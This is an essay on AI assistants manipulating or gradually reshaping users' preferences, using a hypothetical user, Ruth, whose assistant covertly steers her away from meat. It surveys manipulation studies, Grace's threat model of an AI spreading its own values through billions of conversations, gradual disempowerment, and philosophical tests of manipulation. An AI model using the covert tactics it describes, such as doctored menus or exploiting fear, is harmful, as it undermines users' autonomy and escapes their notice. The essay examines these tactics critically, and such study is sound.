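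*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) claims to have measured both persistence and spread. It reports that 120 real people each completed twelve tasks with AI responses, some neutral and others appealing to authority, urgency, majority opinion or altruism. The researchers measured the effects immediately, after a day and after a week.

After a week, the index of persistence was 0.61 for appeals to authority. It was 0.32 for the neutral responses, which contained no manipulation, so about half of the 0.61 may reflect something other than the lasting effects of manipulation.

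They also report that three or more manipulative interactions slowed recovery by an average of 28%. This would be valuable evidence that repetition makes influence harder to undo, if it held up. The persistence figures come from a model borrowed from epidemiology, in which people move from susceptible (S) to influenced (I) to recovered (R):

dI/dt = βSI − (α + ν)I

Here β is the rate at which manipulation takes hold, α is the rate of recovery, and ν represents repeated exposure. As printed, a larger ν makes people leave the influenced group faster, which is the opposite of the reported finding. The paper also reports an effect of framing on its main index of vulnerability of 0.41 (partial eta squared, a measure of explained variation), but the test statistic printed beside it implies about 0.19.

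The evidence on spread is thinner still. Participants read and commented on excerpts from earlier participants' answers rather than talking to one another. The researchers call this simulated discussion. The average influence between participants, 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, comes from the weights that a neural network assigned to the links between them. The researchers used the same weights to estimate that social contact increased the spread of manipulation by 23%. They give no corresponding influence figure for neutral responses. They plan to release the data with the final version of the paper, and until then the study is a reason to investigate spread but provides little evidence of how large it is.

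An AI can also influence people by playing the part of a peer. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people took part in a persuasive dialogue alongside an AI agent that appeared to be another listener. While the agent resisted, people were less willing to accept the persuasion than those in the control condition. When it gave in at the third turn, they became notably more willing. One visible dissenter may therefore help other people resist, at least until it gives in.

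Hegselmann and colleagues modelled eleven people with opinions spaced evenly from 0 to 1 and an ε of 0.15. Three began in the middle quarter of the scale, and a single controller could in principle bring the other eight there within ten steps. But planning such a campaign was surprisingly difficult. They could not establish the best possible result for campaigns of seven, eight or nine steps, and a plan that seemed to convince ten people turned out to convince four when they replaced rounded numbers with exact fractions. Nobody can measure real opinions that precisely, so a detailed long-range plan for steering a group would probably fail, but a company that can keep testing and adjusting doesn't need such a plan.

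Undoing a change meets the same resistance as making it. Once Ruth has reached 0.80, returning her to 0.20 in one step would be a change of 0.60, which she would reject. Her threshold now protects the new preference, even though it failed to protect the old one. A friend who wanted to restore her old preference would have to proceed gradually, perhaps without telling her, as the assistant did. After a sudden change the distance back is just as great, but her habits, her friends and the food in her freezer still fit the old preference and may lead her back to it.

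Developers can deliver either kind of influence to millions of users, but people notice an abrupt change sooner because it reaches everyone at once and they can compare the model with the one they had last week. OpenAI began to withdraw the sycophantic version of GPT-4o three days after releasing it. If the model had become slightly more flattering every month for two years, enough people might never have complained at once.

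| | Blunt manipulation | Gradual shaping |
|---|---|---|
| **Detection** | Obvious if the person can see how far she has moved, but it may look like an ordinary conversation | Hard to notice from day to day, easy to see in a long record |
| **Resistance** | May provoke refusal or backlash, but leaves no time to get help | Each step is easy to accept, but there is time to think, consult others and leave |
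| **Attribution of cause** | Usually one event to examine, unless a crisis at the same time offers another explanation | Many possible causes, which usually take a randomised comparison to separate |
| **Reversal** | Effects on policy views mostly fade within months, and old habits may pull her back | Little evidence on fading after long exposure, and her habits may have changed with her |
| **Scale** | Can reach millions together, who may all notice together | Can reach millions who drift together, leaving nobody to compare with |

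### Changing the values of a society

Grace (2024), in *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, points out that people's tastes are always changing, from wanting eleven children in one era to wanting cushions that look like cats in another. An AI with unusual aims might therefore do better to promote them than to hide them until it could seize power, which is what many discussions of AI risk assume it would do. Grace imagines an AI that wants things to have red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could design a flag, start a slang word or make videos. If it talked to billions of people every day, it could take the value of stripes for granted in those conversations, or imply that the elite already loved them.

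Grace argues from expected returns that an AI has no obvious reason to stake everything on a small chance of taking over the whole world, since taking control of 1% of it might yield about 1% of the future. The argument works if the AI's gains grow in proportion to its share and if it can keep that share. Grace admits that a small share might be lost at some point in a long struggle between values, but replies that whoever ends up with everything might also have started small.

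She infers that such AI systems would be more visible than ones that lie in wait, and that we might see powerful attempts to change human values well before any AI could take over the world. The first inference holds for flags and videos, but not for covert gradual shaping, such as an AI taking stripes for granted in billions of conversations.

It is also unclear how bad the result would be. Grace limits her claim to fairly superficial wants, which are closer to preferences than to deep values, and calls the idea "just a thought". She thinks that people could at worst lose everything they care about before any AI was close to taking over, and at best might go on happily talking to one another in symbols that also satisfied some obscure urge of the AI. A reader of *Partial value takeover without world takeover* replied that stripes are harmless, but that an AI might want people to spend all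 their time making them. On this view, the harm depends on how far people could still pursue their own values while satisfying the AI's.

Human culture could also drift without any AI trying to change it. In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over work that used to need them. Until now, a culture that stopped its members from working or raising children tended to lose out to others. If AI does the work and produces most of the stories, songs and arguments, that limit disappears. Culture could then evolve in ways that harm people, and some of it could spread by exploiting their weaknesses. Economic power also shapes culture, so losing influence over one could speed up the loss of influence over the other.

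The critical reply *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that the old limit on culture would disappear, but argues that other limits would remain. Even if AI supplied most culture, people would still own the wealth and decide what to consume. Anyone whom AI exploited would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy the people who were flourishing. Because the process would be slow, humanity could study it as it happened and respond better than it could today.

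Each of these protections depends on people's standards staying the same while their culture changes. Consumers can discipline AI companies by choosing what they like, but not if the companies' products are changing what they like. Copying people who flourish works only while people can still recognise flourishing. Like Ruth at her fourth review, a society would judge the latest step by standards that the earlier steps had changed. The reply also predicts that wealth will become much more concentrated, in which case the demand that restrains culture would come mainly from a few rich people.

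The reply also gives a better case for the view it criticises. In its scenario, companies sell AI products that flatter and manipulate their users in increasingly subtle ways. People adopt beliefs that justify relying on these products, claim not to care what happens in twenty years, and prefer AI systems that play down the risks. They take warnings as attacks on their status. A sensible minority holds out, but its share of the world's resources keeps shrinking. There is plenty of time to respond, but hardly anyone wants to. The reply still treats the disempowerment of everyone as much less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

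*gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* answers critics who expect one part of society to rescue another. The state can regulate the economy, culture can influence the state, and economic power can shape culture, so each rescue sounds reasonable by itself. But all three systems depend less on people as AI improves, and every rescue puts more strain on whichever system has to keep people in power. This is a good objection to relying on a single rescuer, but it doesn't show that all three must fail together, since they might weaken at different speeds.

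Jedlička objects that such scenarios treat the public as onlookers and include only feedback loops that make matters worse, although new technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it.

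These examples fit the loss of jobs better than the loss of preferences. The textile workers knew what they had lost and could point to the machine that took it. People whose tastes have drifted may not feel that they have lost anything, and they have no obvious machine to smash.

Jedlička expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. A society that changed more slowly could then show the others how far they had moved, as a friend with a different assistant does for Ruth. That would work only if its people were not getting their news, entertainment and advice from the same few models as the others.

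## What makes changing someone's preferences wrong, and whether speed matters

Ruth stops wanting meat in all four versions of her story. If only some versions wrong her, the wrong must lie in how her preference changed. Harm alone doesn't explain the wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target, because people also object to manipulation meant for their own good.

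Most philosophers don't think manipulation is always wrong. In the entry's example, an interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. On one view, the manipulation is still somewhat wrong, but saving lives outweighs that, so he should use an honest method if one would work. On another, the usual presumption against manipulation doesn't apply here, so he has no reason to prefer an honest method. No lives are at stake in Ruth's dinner example, so any version of it that counts as manipulation needs a different justification.

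### Leading someone into a faulty state of mind

In 1996, the American philosopher Robert Noggle proposed an influential account of manipulation, which Werner (2024) explains and criticises in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*. Noggle compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that each have an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should fit what the person thinks she has reason to do, and emotions should draw her attention to what matters most. A manipulator intentionally moves her levers away from the settings he thinks are right for her. On this account, manipulation resembles lying, because a liar says what he himself believes to be false.

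The consoling conversation fits this account well. The assistant attaches Ruth's fear for her father to the food in her freezer. Diet may contribute to heart disease, but her fear that night is much greater than any evidence about her own dinners would justify.

The doctored menu is harder to assess. The dull photographs give Ruth a slightly false idea of how good the beef would taste, and the praise conditions her to like beans. But one dull photograph hardly wrongs anybody, and the account has no rule for adding up a year of them. The account handles the case better if we look for a single large fault, which is Ruth's false belief that she has simply gone off meat. She might well stop trusting the menu if she learned otherwise.

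Werner objects to Noggle's use of the influencer's own ideals as the standard for manipulation. Noggle accepts that a racist who sincerely thinks his listeners ought to feel racial fear does not manipulate them by inciting it. Werner imagines Egon, who sincerely believes that other people's minds are in their ideal state when they serve his interests. On Noggle's account, Egon could never manipulate anyone for his own benefit, whatever methods he used. By the same reasoning, a developer who sincerely believed that everyone should dread meat could build the consoling conversation without manipulating Ruth.

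This is a serious problem when the influencer is an AI, which may have no view about how Ruth ought to feel. Noggle rejected using the target's own ideals because an influencer who didn't know them could never tell whether he was manipulating her. That objection is weaker when the influencer is an assistant that has talked with Ruth every evening for a year. Her own standards for what should frighten or persuade her are probably the best ones to use, and she can be asked about them.

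In 2025, Noggle extended his account to manipulation by pressure. He now defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty state of mind or a choice against one's own better judgement. This definition covers the assistant's nightly laments about the calves if Ruth gives in for the sake of peace while still seeing nothing wrong with veal.

### Influence that stays hidden

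*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. The influence counts as covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand her own decision.

Both secret versions of Ruth's story meet this definition, but they rely on different weaknesses. The doctored menu relies on nearly everybody's tendency to choose what comes first or looks best. The consoling conversation relies on a weakness particular to Ruth that week. Susser and colleagues give a similar example of a psychiatrist who advertises to people suspected of having depression, at the times of day when they are thought to feel worst.

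They also explain why influence through technology tends to become less noticeable. Once people are used to a device, they pay attention only to what it shows them. In January, Ruth might notice that her assistant suggests lentils unusually often, but by June she reads the menu without thinking about the assistant's part in it. On this account, a gradual influence can become more manipulative over the year without the assistant doing anything new. The company could make it less manipulative by showing her a record of how her menus and choices had changed.

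The usual objection to defining manipulation as covert influence is that some manipulation, such as guilt trips and nagging, is open. Susser and colleagues suspect that most such cases are failed attempts at covert influence, and reply that someone who knows about an influence can take it into account when she decides. This may be true of a clumsy flatterer, but not of a child who repeatedly asks for a puppy. The child wants to be noticed, and the requests are no easier to bear when the parent knows what he is doing.

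Klenk concludes in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation is sometimes hidden but always careless. He thinks manipulators don't care whether their method shows the other person any reason to do what the manipulator wants. The child would be as happy to get the puppy by wearing his parents down as by convincing them. Klenk later replaced "carelessness" with "indifference", explaining in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the earlier word made people think of lazy manipulators, when many are meticulous. By his account, both secret versions of Ruth's story are wrong, and so is an evening of insults made openly.

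### Power that nobody checks

According to another tradition, the wrong lies in the relationship between the two parties. In the republican theory of freedom, associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices whenever it likes and nothing makes it take the other's interests into account. A slave is therefore unfree even if the master is kind and never gives an order.

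By this standard, Ruth has grounds for complaint even in the version where she agreed to a plan. If the company could replace the plan with a doctored menu without anyone knowing, her tastes depend on its goodwill, even if it never tries to change them.

This account fits AI companies well because they have much more power over users' minds than users have over theirs. Performative power captures the same idea, since it measures how far a company could steer its users. But a commenter on *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* points out that the measure covers one step of influence at a time. A company that could move Ruth by only one point a week would seem fairly harmless, even if it could do so every week for years.

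We can't use domination to determine which of the four conversations or menus wronged Ruth, because the verdict is the same for all of them. It is more useful for working out what she is owed. A promise by the company to be gentle would leave its power intact, whereas outside inspection and an easy way to switch assistants would reduce it.

### Is the new preference really hers?

Susser and colleagues trace all the harms of manipulation to a loss of autonomy, which they understand as the capacity to make meaningfully independent decisions. Following the philosopher John Christman, they divide it into competency and authenticity. A competent person can think through her choices and act on them. Her values are authentic if she endorses them as her own on reflection.

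The doctored menu leaves most of Ruth's competence intact. She can still compare recipes, stick to a budget and change her mind. Whether her new preference is authentic depends on what makes any preference a person's own, which has long been disputed.

Harry Frankfurt's answer is structural, based on how a person's attitudes fit together now. He distinguished wanting something from wanting to have that want, so meta-preferences are central to his account. An addict who hates his craving is moved by a desire he doesn't identify with, while a willing addict has the same craving and is glad to have it. On Frankfurt's view, it doesn't matter how someone came to identify with a desire, as long as they do identify with it.

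A gradual change can pass this test at every stage, because Ruth's ideals have time to follow her tastes. Suppose again that her preference for meatless dinners rises from 0.20 to 0.80 in twelve monthly steps of 0.05. Her ideal, which is how strong she would like that preference to be, also starts at 0.20 and moves halfway toward her actual preference each month. The gap between the two never reaches 0.10, so she never feels much at odds with herself during the year.

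If her preference instead jumped to 0.80 overnight, she would wake up with a gap of 0.60 and might well feel that something had happened to her. That gap would shrink to 0.30 after a month and to less than 0.08 after three. Frankfurt's test would therefore count against the sudden change only for a while, and would never count against the gradual one. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever ideals adapt to habits and the steps are small enough.

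Historical views add a condition about how the person acquired the preference. Alfred Mele imagines two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann has made herself exceptionally hard-working over many years. Beth is more easy-going until her dean has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values overnight. Beth now endorses her devotion to work as fully as Ann does, so a purely structural view implies that they are equally autonomous. Mele thinks Beth's new values are not autonomously hers, because the brainwashers bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mental life.

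Mele's reason applies less clearly to the doctored menu, because Ruth used those capacities all year when she read the menus, tasted the stews and decided what to cook. Christman's condition fits this case better. Roughly, a change meets it if she would not have resisted the process had she attended to it, and if she could now reflect on that history without feeling alienated from the result. If the company showed Ruth its records in December and she was appalled, the change would not meet the condition.

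But Ruth might not object, either because she doesn't mind or because a year of warm praise has taught her to trust the assistant too much. Christman requires that the reflection itself be free of distortion, and here that is in doubt. Asking what she would have said in January would help, though it would give her earlier views priority over everything she learned later. So a perfectly executed gradual change passes the structural test, but whether it fails the historical one is open to argument.

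The historical view also has to account for ordinary upbringing. Nobody chooses their parents or the food they grow up with, and most people never examine either influence. Susser and colleagues accept that people become autonomous within a society that shapes them. For autonomy, they require only that a person could in principle reflect on her motives and endorse them, not that she does so each time.

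Questioning whether someone's preferences are their own also risks disrespect. If Ruth is a contented vegetarian, telling her that the preference isn't really hers is insulting. The Stanford entry cites a critic who sees contempt in how readily two economists blame manipulation for choices they would not have made, often the choices of people poorer than they are.

I think people should respect Ruth's preference because she now holds it, however she came to hold it. But her endorsement doesn't excuse what the company did to produce it. Similarly, if two friends marry because somebody lied to each of them about the other, their marriage is real, but the lie was still wrong. The structural view is a better guide to how others should treat Ruth, and the historical view is a better guide to whether the company wronged her.

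*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can be fully autonomous and still be manipulated, and that empirical testing is needed to show that manipulative technology reduces autonomy. The claim about testing is right if autonomy means competence or present endorsement, since researchers could measure both before and after someone uses the technology. If autonomy depends partly on how a person's preferences were formed, covert influence counts against it whatever the measurements show.

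### The ability to steer the change

Nora Ammann, who works on AI safety, judges a change in someone's values by the process that produced it. She calls the change illegitimate if the person lacked the ability to determine it for herself and correct its course, or if something significantly impeded that ability. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she asks that AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. An assistant that protected Ruth's love of steak from every new idea would fail the second requirement.

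The agreed plan passes easily, since Ruth chose its direction and can stop it any month. The doctored menu fails because, although Ruth could have ignored it or deleted the app at any time, she can't correct a change she doesn't know is happening. For the same reason, an opt-out button buried in the settings doesn't make a hidden change legitimate.

The standard is useful because people who disagree about meat can accept it. A cattle farmer and an animal advocate could both object to the doctored menu without settling what Ruth ought to eat. But Ammann doesn't rely on procedure alone. She warns that an assistant's job might be easier if it narrowed someone's tastes until they always asked for burger and fries. This would be wrong partly because the person loses their say and partly because they end up with poorer values than before. The second objection is about the outcome, so it would apply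 even if they had agreed to every step.

Some good changes also happen without the person doing much to direct them. Ruth might read a novel about a farm because it was the only book in a holiday cottage, and never enjoy lamb again. Other good changes, such as those that come with having a child, can't be stopped halfway. Under a strict requirement that people control how their preferences change, both kinds would be wrong. A looser requirement would rule out only changes that someone else took control of, which seems closer to what people object to.

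The person directing the change also changes along the way, as Ruth did between her reviews in the last section. By autumn, she may be free to reverse the changes but no longer want to. The standard can ensure that she is always able to stop the process, but not that she will keep using that ability as she would have in January.

The commenter on Ammann's essay thinks that even a well-meaning company would struggle to specify which changes are legitimate. He would judge a system's actions by the preferences the person would have had without it. This limits how bad the result can be by her own standards, because the system gains nothing by leading her to a state that her uninfluenced self would hate. He admits that it would also rule out some welcome changes, since an uninfluenced Ruth might never have tried dal.

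### Whether the process could have led anywhere

Another test doesn't require knowing anyone's intentions. Suppose a beef company had bought the assistant instead of a lentil company. If the same methods would then have left Ruth devoted to steak, her preference depended on who owned the assistant and not on any reason to eat one or the other. If an operator can use a process to lead people to any conclusion it chooses, the process doesn't depend on whether there are good reasons for that conclusion. The chatbot that raised the same people's moral ratings in some cases and lowered them in others gives some reason to suspect such a process, though it proves little by itself.

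In *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, Armstrong proposes a version of the test for AI systems that learn what people want. He suggests that the learning is honest if the human's final values don't depend sensitively on the AI's initial ones. He then gives a counterexample in which an AI turns someone into a yes-man who agrees to whatever it suggests, rather than a fanatic for one cause. A yes-man would be useful to systems with very different goals, so her final values would be much the same whichever system she met, and the AI would pass the test. If Ruth had learned to cook whatever her assistant put first, she would have turned out the same with the lentil company as with the beef company.

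We could detect this from what she goes on to eat, because that would depend on who owned the assistant. But there would be nothing to detect until an owner used her obedience. The domination account explains what is wrong before then.

Armstrong's later work makes the idea exact, at the cost of moving it from the person to the machine. *Learning and manipulating learning* calls a learning process unriggable if the AI cannot change, by its own choice of actions, what it should expect to conclude. In symbols,

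E[P(R | h) | π] is the same for every π,

where R is one possible account of what the person wants, h is everything the AI has observed by the end, and π is the policy it follows. Suppose Ruth's assistant thinks it equally likely that she prefers beans or beef. If it asks her, it will become certain of one or the other, but before asking it should expect each answer half the time, so the average is still a half. If it doesn't ask, it stays at a half. If it works on her until she is sure to answer "beans", the average rises to one, and the process has been rigged.

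The paper that Armstrong's post introduces proves that rigging can be disastrous for the person. For any process that an AI can rig, there is some way of scoring her possible preferences under which the AI's optimal strategy is certain to satisfy every one of them less well than another strategy would.

Unriggable learning isn't enough to protect her, though, because it only stops the AI from tampering with its evidence about what she wants. A commenter gives the example of an AI whose developers have already decided that the human wants whatever makes her smile most. The AI has nothing left to learn, so it has no learning process to rig, but it still has a reason to inject her with a drug that makes her smile.

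Applied to people, the test also gives some false alarms. A great barrister might win a case from either side with honest arguments, and we wouldn't say she had manipulated the jury. The test works best when nobody answers back and no facts could have stopped the operator from succeeding. It also misses some manipulation, such as a lie that can only make people afraid of meat. In matters of taste, there may be no correct answer to track. A gradual programme could probably teach Ruth to like either tripe or tofu. If she chose the programme, she is the operator, so it isn't alarming that the result depends on her choice.

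### The four versions compared

The table applies the tests to Ruth's four versions. It assumes the slaughterhouse footage on the open evening is representative, and that Ruth would have objected to both secret versions if she had known about them. It leaves out domination, because that depends on the company's power in every version.

| Test | Open evening | Consoling conversation | Agreed plan | Doctored menu |
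|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty state of mind** | Passes | Fails, because her fear is misplaced | Passes | Fails, slightly at each step and seriously in what she believes about the cause |
| **Hidden influence** | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| **Structural autonomy** | Passes if her ideals changed too | May fail until her ideals catch up | Passes | Passes throughout |
| **Historical autonomy** | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails on Christman's view, less clearly on Mele's |
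| **Ability to steer** | Passes if she can argue and stop, though she has little time | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| **Sensitivity to the operator** | Passes if the case for meat would have persuaded her less | Fails if the assistant could have tied her fear to anything | Passes, since Ruth chose the aim | Fails, since the beef could have come first |

Most of the tests give different results for the open and secret versions, but only structural autonomy gives very different results for the two secret versions. The open versions do better partly because they contain little else to object to. An evening of insults would fail several tests even if it were announced in advance. Still, speed alone doesn't decide whether a change passes any test in the table.

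### Does speed matter in itself?

We can test whether speed matters morally in itself by changing it and keeping everything else the same. Suppose the assistant spread the consoling conversation over thirty nights, with one frightening remark each night and the same hidden aim. Ruth would have no less reason to complain. If it compressed the doctored menu into a week without making it easier to notice, that would wrong her in the same way as the longer version. Plenty of sudden changes are also innocent. Someone who gives up meat after five minutes in an abattoir may have understood something important.

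In an example from Susser and colleagues, a bad habit that someone has fought all her life suddenly disappears. She is glad to be rid of it, but confused and suspicious about why it went. She is troubled because she can't explain the change, although the example seems to count against sudden change. If the habit had faded over a year for equally hidden reasons, she would understand herself no better and would just be less likely to wonder about it.

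One could reply that a very large and sudden change threatens a person's identity. If all of Ruth's values were replaced overnight, it might be unclear whether she was still the same person, whereas she could change just as much over forty years and remain herself. This may be a real exception, but it depends on the size of the change as much as its speed, and an AI that only puts her off meat changes too little to threaten her identity.

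A more promising defence of slowness is that it gives a person time to fit a new preference into their life. During the agreed year, Ruth can find out whether meatless dinners suit her health, her budget and her Sunday lunches with her father, and she can keep what fits and drop what doesn't. The open evening gives her the new preference before she has tried living with it.

But the doctored menu lets her integrate the preference too. She learns eleven bean recipes and tells her friends that she has gone off meat. If she starts to drift back, the assistant moves the sausages down another two places on the menu. Integration is evidence that a preference suits her only if she could have dropped it had it not suited her. If the assistant overrides every sign that it doesn't, the year shows only how much she can get used to, and it makes the change harder to undo.

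The opposite argument is that slowness makes manipulation worse by using the person's own reflection. Massimo Renzo, whose work the Stanford entry describes, holds that manipulation exploits a person's rational agency instead of bypassing it. The manipulator needs her to deliberate, and he arranges for her deliberation to serve his ends. On this view, manipulation is an especially objectionable way of using her as a means, because it uses her ability to act for reasons.

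Over a year, the assistant can use far more of Ruth's own reasoning. Each month, she notices that she is eating less meat and looks for an explanation. She might decide that beans are cheaper, that she sleeps better, or that she never cared for mince. By December she has a case for vegetarianism, mostly in her own words, and will defend it. In the experiments on AI writing assistants, people seemed partly to persuade themselves, which suggests that this can begin within a single session. After the consoling conversation, by contrast, her old opinions are largely intact, and when the fear fades she can use them to criticise what happened.

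This argument needs two qualifications. First, some of Ruth's reasons may be good ones. If beans are cheaper, she has learned something true, even though a doctored menu prompted her to look. Second, people can also use reflection this way in a single conversation, since they are quick to find reasons for what they already feel. Slowness therefore gives a covert influence more time to supply her with slanted evidence and lets her build more on it, but it doesn't add a new kind of wrong.

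Speed therefore matters because of its effects on the person, which depend largely on how much she knows. A slower change is usually better if Ruth knows what is going on, because she has time to test it, but often worse if she doesn't, because she has longer to adopt someone else's choice as her own. There are exceptions. A slow, secret change may be discovered before it is complete, and exploiting a frightened woman on the night of her father's heart attack is cruel in a way that arranging photographs is not.

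### Can unintended drift be manipulation?

Now suppose that nobody is trying to put Ruth off meat. The company tests different menus and keeps those that earn the highest ratings, and after a year Ruth and thousands of others have gone off meat. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, so by their definition nobody has manipulated her.

The Stanford entry lists several ways to handle such cases. We could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and deny that these cases are manipulation. Some philosophers compromise by saying that technology manipulates in a looser sense, or that its influence is only manipulation-like. Others attribute the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it. Full intention seems too strict a requirement even for humans, since small children and people with certain personality disorders can behave manipulatively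 without planning to. Marcia Baron requires only that the manipulator aims to get another person to do what the manipulator wants and is reckless about how.

If manipulation didn't require intention, accidental influences would count as manipulation, such as a wet summer that puts Ruth off barbecues. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* avoids this by considering only non-accidental influence. We must still decide which kinds of preference drift are accidental.

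A commenter on Ammann's essay distinguished accidental side effects from influence that a system has an incentive to exert. Recommenders that maximise immediate clicks often make people's viewing more alike, which he compared to the arrival of television changing people's habits without anyone aiming to change them. Ammann replied that whether an effect is accidental depends on what we count as part of the optimiser. A recommender may be optimised only for the next click, but the company that runs it keeps whichever recommender makes the most money, and so selects for changes in users that no single program is optimised to produce.

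Ruth's menus could fall on either side of this line. If lentils photographed well and her tastes followed, the change was a side effect. If the company kept a menu because it made people easier to please, the change in Ruth's tastes helps explain the company's choice, and calling it an accident is misleading. Klenk's indifference view fits this second case, because the company chose the menu without regard to whether it gave Ruth any reason to prefer beans. But his view needs some limit, because the smell of a bakery and a sad chord in a film aren't there to reveal reasons either, and few people would call them manipulation.

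We can object to an influence without deciding whether it counts as manipulation. Ammann's standard doesn't require intention, so a drift in Ruth's tastes that she couldn't see or correct is illegitimate even if no one manipulated her. Sophie Gibert, whose view the Stanford entry also discusses, argues that manipulation is never wrong as such, only when it violates some other right. If she is correct, it would be more useful to ask what rights Ruth has over her own tastes than whether her assistant manipulated her.

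The company's knowledge may matter more than its original intent. In the first year, it could honestly say that it had only been trying to improve people's dinners. But it could see the drift in its records much sooner than Ruth could notice it. If it saw that the menus were causing the drift and kept them because the ratings were good, its conduct in the second year would be at least reckless. If it avoided looking so that it could keep claiming ignorance, it would have little better excuse.

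## Whether influence meant to benefit people can be acceptable

Suppose the company behind Ruth's assistant gains nothing if she chooses lentils. Her doctor has told her that her cholesterol is high, and the assistant alters the menu for her own good. If it does this without asking her, this is paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices or preferences, without her consent, for her own benefit. The photographs of beef are as dull as before, but the motive is much better, and that seems to make some moral difference.

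### Why some influence may be welcome

Parents make children share their toys long before the children see the point, and many of those children grow up wanting to share. Teachers try to get students to like reading, and therapists help patients lose desires that are ruining their lives. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that schools and public health services treat shaping preferences as part of their job. Carroll and colleagues note that people may use a tutoring program or a therapy chatbot mainly because it will influence them.

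Refusing to influence someone can also leave him worse off. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who starts using a therapy chatbot while he endorses his unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that served his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them later.

Other preferences are suspect because of how they formed. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference, because the fox's wants have shrunk, without his noticing, to fit what he can get. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described malnourished women in southern India who had no reliable clean water. They seemed to feel no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently.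 The programme changed what the women wanted, and it would be odd to say that it wronged them.

Critics think this argument proves too much. Donald Bruckner has defended many adaptive preferences. A woman who gives up on becoming a concert pianist and comes to love teaching the piano isn't making a mistake. Serene Khader has warned outsiders against assuming that people who make the best of bad options don't want better ones.

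Deprivation also gives a better reason to change someone's circumstances than to change her mind. If the fox gave up on grapes because the vine was too high, a friend could lower the vine and see whether he still refuses them. Nussbaum wants governments to guarantee people certain capabilities, such as being able to eat well, and let each person decide whether to use them, so someone with plenty of food may still fast. An AI assistant could take the same approach by telling people about help they are entitled to and filling in the forms.

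A more general defence of benevolent influence is that nobody can avoid influencing people. Kanwal and Tran argue that systems that structure our interactions are never neutral. Even asking people what they want can affect the answer. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die. On this view, if the assistant cannot avoid shaping Ruth's tastes, it may as well shape them for the better.

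This makes the company responsible for its menu, but it doesn't entitle it to pursue whatever result it thinks best. Some influence is unavoidable, like the jostling on the crowded subway car, but that doesn't excuse a hidden campaign to change Ruth. The company could ask her how she wants the list sorted.

### Nudges and bans

Thaler and Sunstein defend a mild kind of paternalism in *Nudge* (2008). For example, an employer can get staff to save more, without forbidding anything, by enrolling them in a pension scheme unless they opt out. They say that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves", and that officials should use only nudges they would be willing to defend in public. The second test would allow a note reading "lentils first, because of your cholesterol", but not the dull photographs, because no company would want to explain them.

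The first test is hard to apply when a nudge changes the preferences people use to judge it, which Sunstein has since acknowledged some nudges do. If Ruth goes off meat, she may judge herself better off, but she might have been just as content eating steak if the assistant had left her alone. The economist Robert Sugden makes the related objection that people often have no settled preference beneath their mistakes for a planner to discover. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, worries that nudging exploits people's foibles instead of helping them choose better, which he thinks is disrespectful even when it works.

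The doctored menu also differs from a pension default because it consists of hundreds of nudges. An employee can undo the default by filling in a form, but by December Ruth may no longer want to undo the menu's effects on her.

Sarah Conly goes much further than Thaler and Sunstein. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she argues that people are often so bad at pursuing their own long-term goals that the state should ban some of the things that get in the way, such as cigarettes, if a ban would work and do more good than harm. She thinks nudges are manipulative and less effective than bans. Her critics reply, in the spirit of John Stuart Mill, that officials know less about people's lives than those people do, and can easily abuse a power to restrict people for their own good. They add that some smokers may value smoking more than a few extra years of life.

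Even if Conly is right about bans, her argument doesn't extend to changing what people want. A smoker who can't buy cigarettes still wants them, and she can protest that the ban was a mistake or vote against the government. If an AI removes her craving without her consent, it interferes less with her life than the ban does, but it also removes her reason to object.

One could reply that removing the craving is kinder, since she wouldn't spend years wanting something she can't have. That is a good reason to offer her the treatment, and she might well accept.

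### Asking her first

Suppose Ruth tells her AI assistant, "I want to stop eating bacon. Please help me." Helping her isn't paternalistic, because she consented in advance. Advance consent is the best available justification for this kind of influence, but it works differently for blunt manipulation and gradual shaping.

Consenting to a single strong intervention is like consenting to an operation. Ruth can know when it will start and finish, and she can show the plan to a friend. But if the persuasion can change her in one evening, she may have no chance to withdraw partway through. So the assistant has to tell her about the method and its risks before starting.

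A gradual plan gives Ruth many chances to withdraw, but the assistant may go beyond what she agreed to. In January she consented to losing her taste for bacon, and by October the assistant may be changing her taste for cheese. If she renewed her consent each month, she would be doing so after the plan had already changed her, as with her reviews of each step. It would be safer for her to fix the goal and the end date at the start.

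Ruth could even consent to some secrecy. Patients in drug trials agree that they may receive a placebo without knowing it, and she might say, "Do whatever works, and don't tell me how." The method would still be covert, but she would know that she was being influenced and for what purpose. Both sides would normally understand that such permission has limits. It wouldn't cover falsely telling her that her father was dying from eating bacon.

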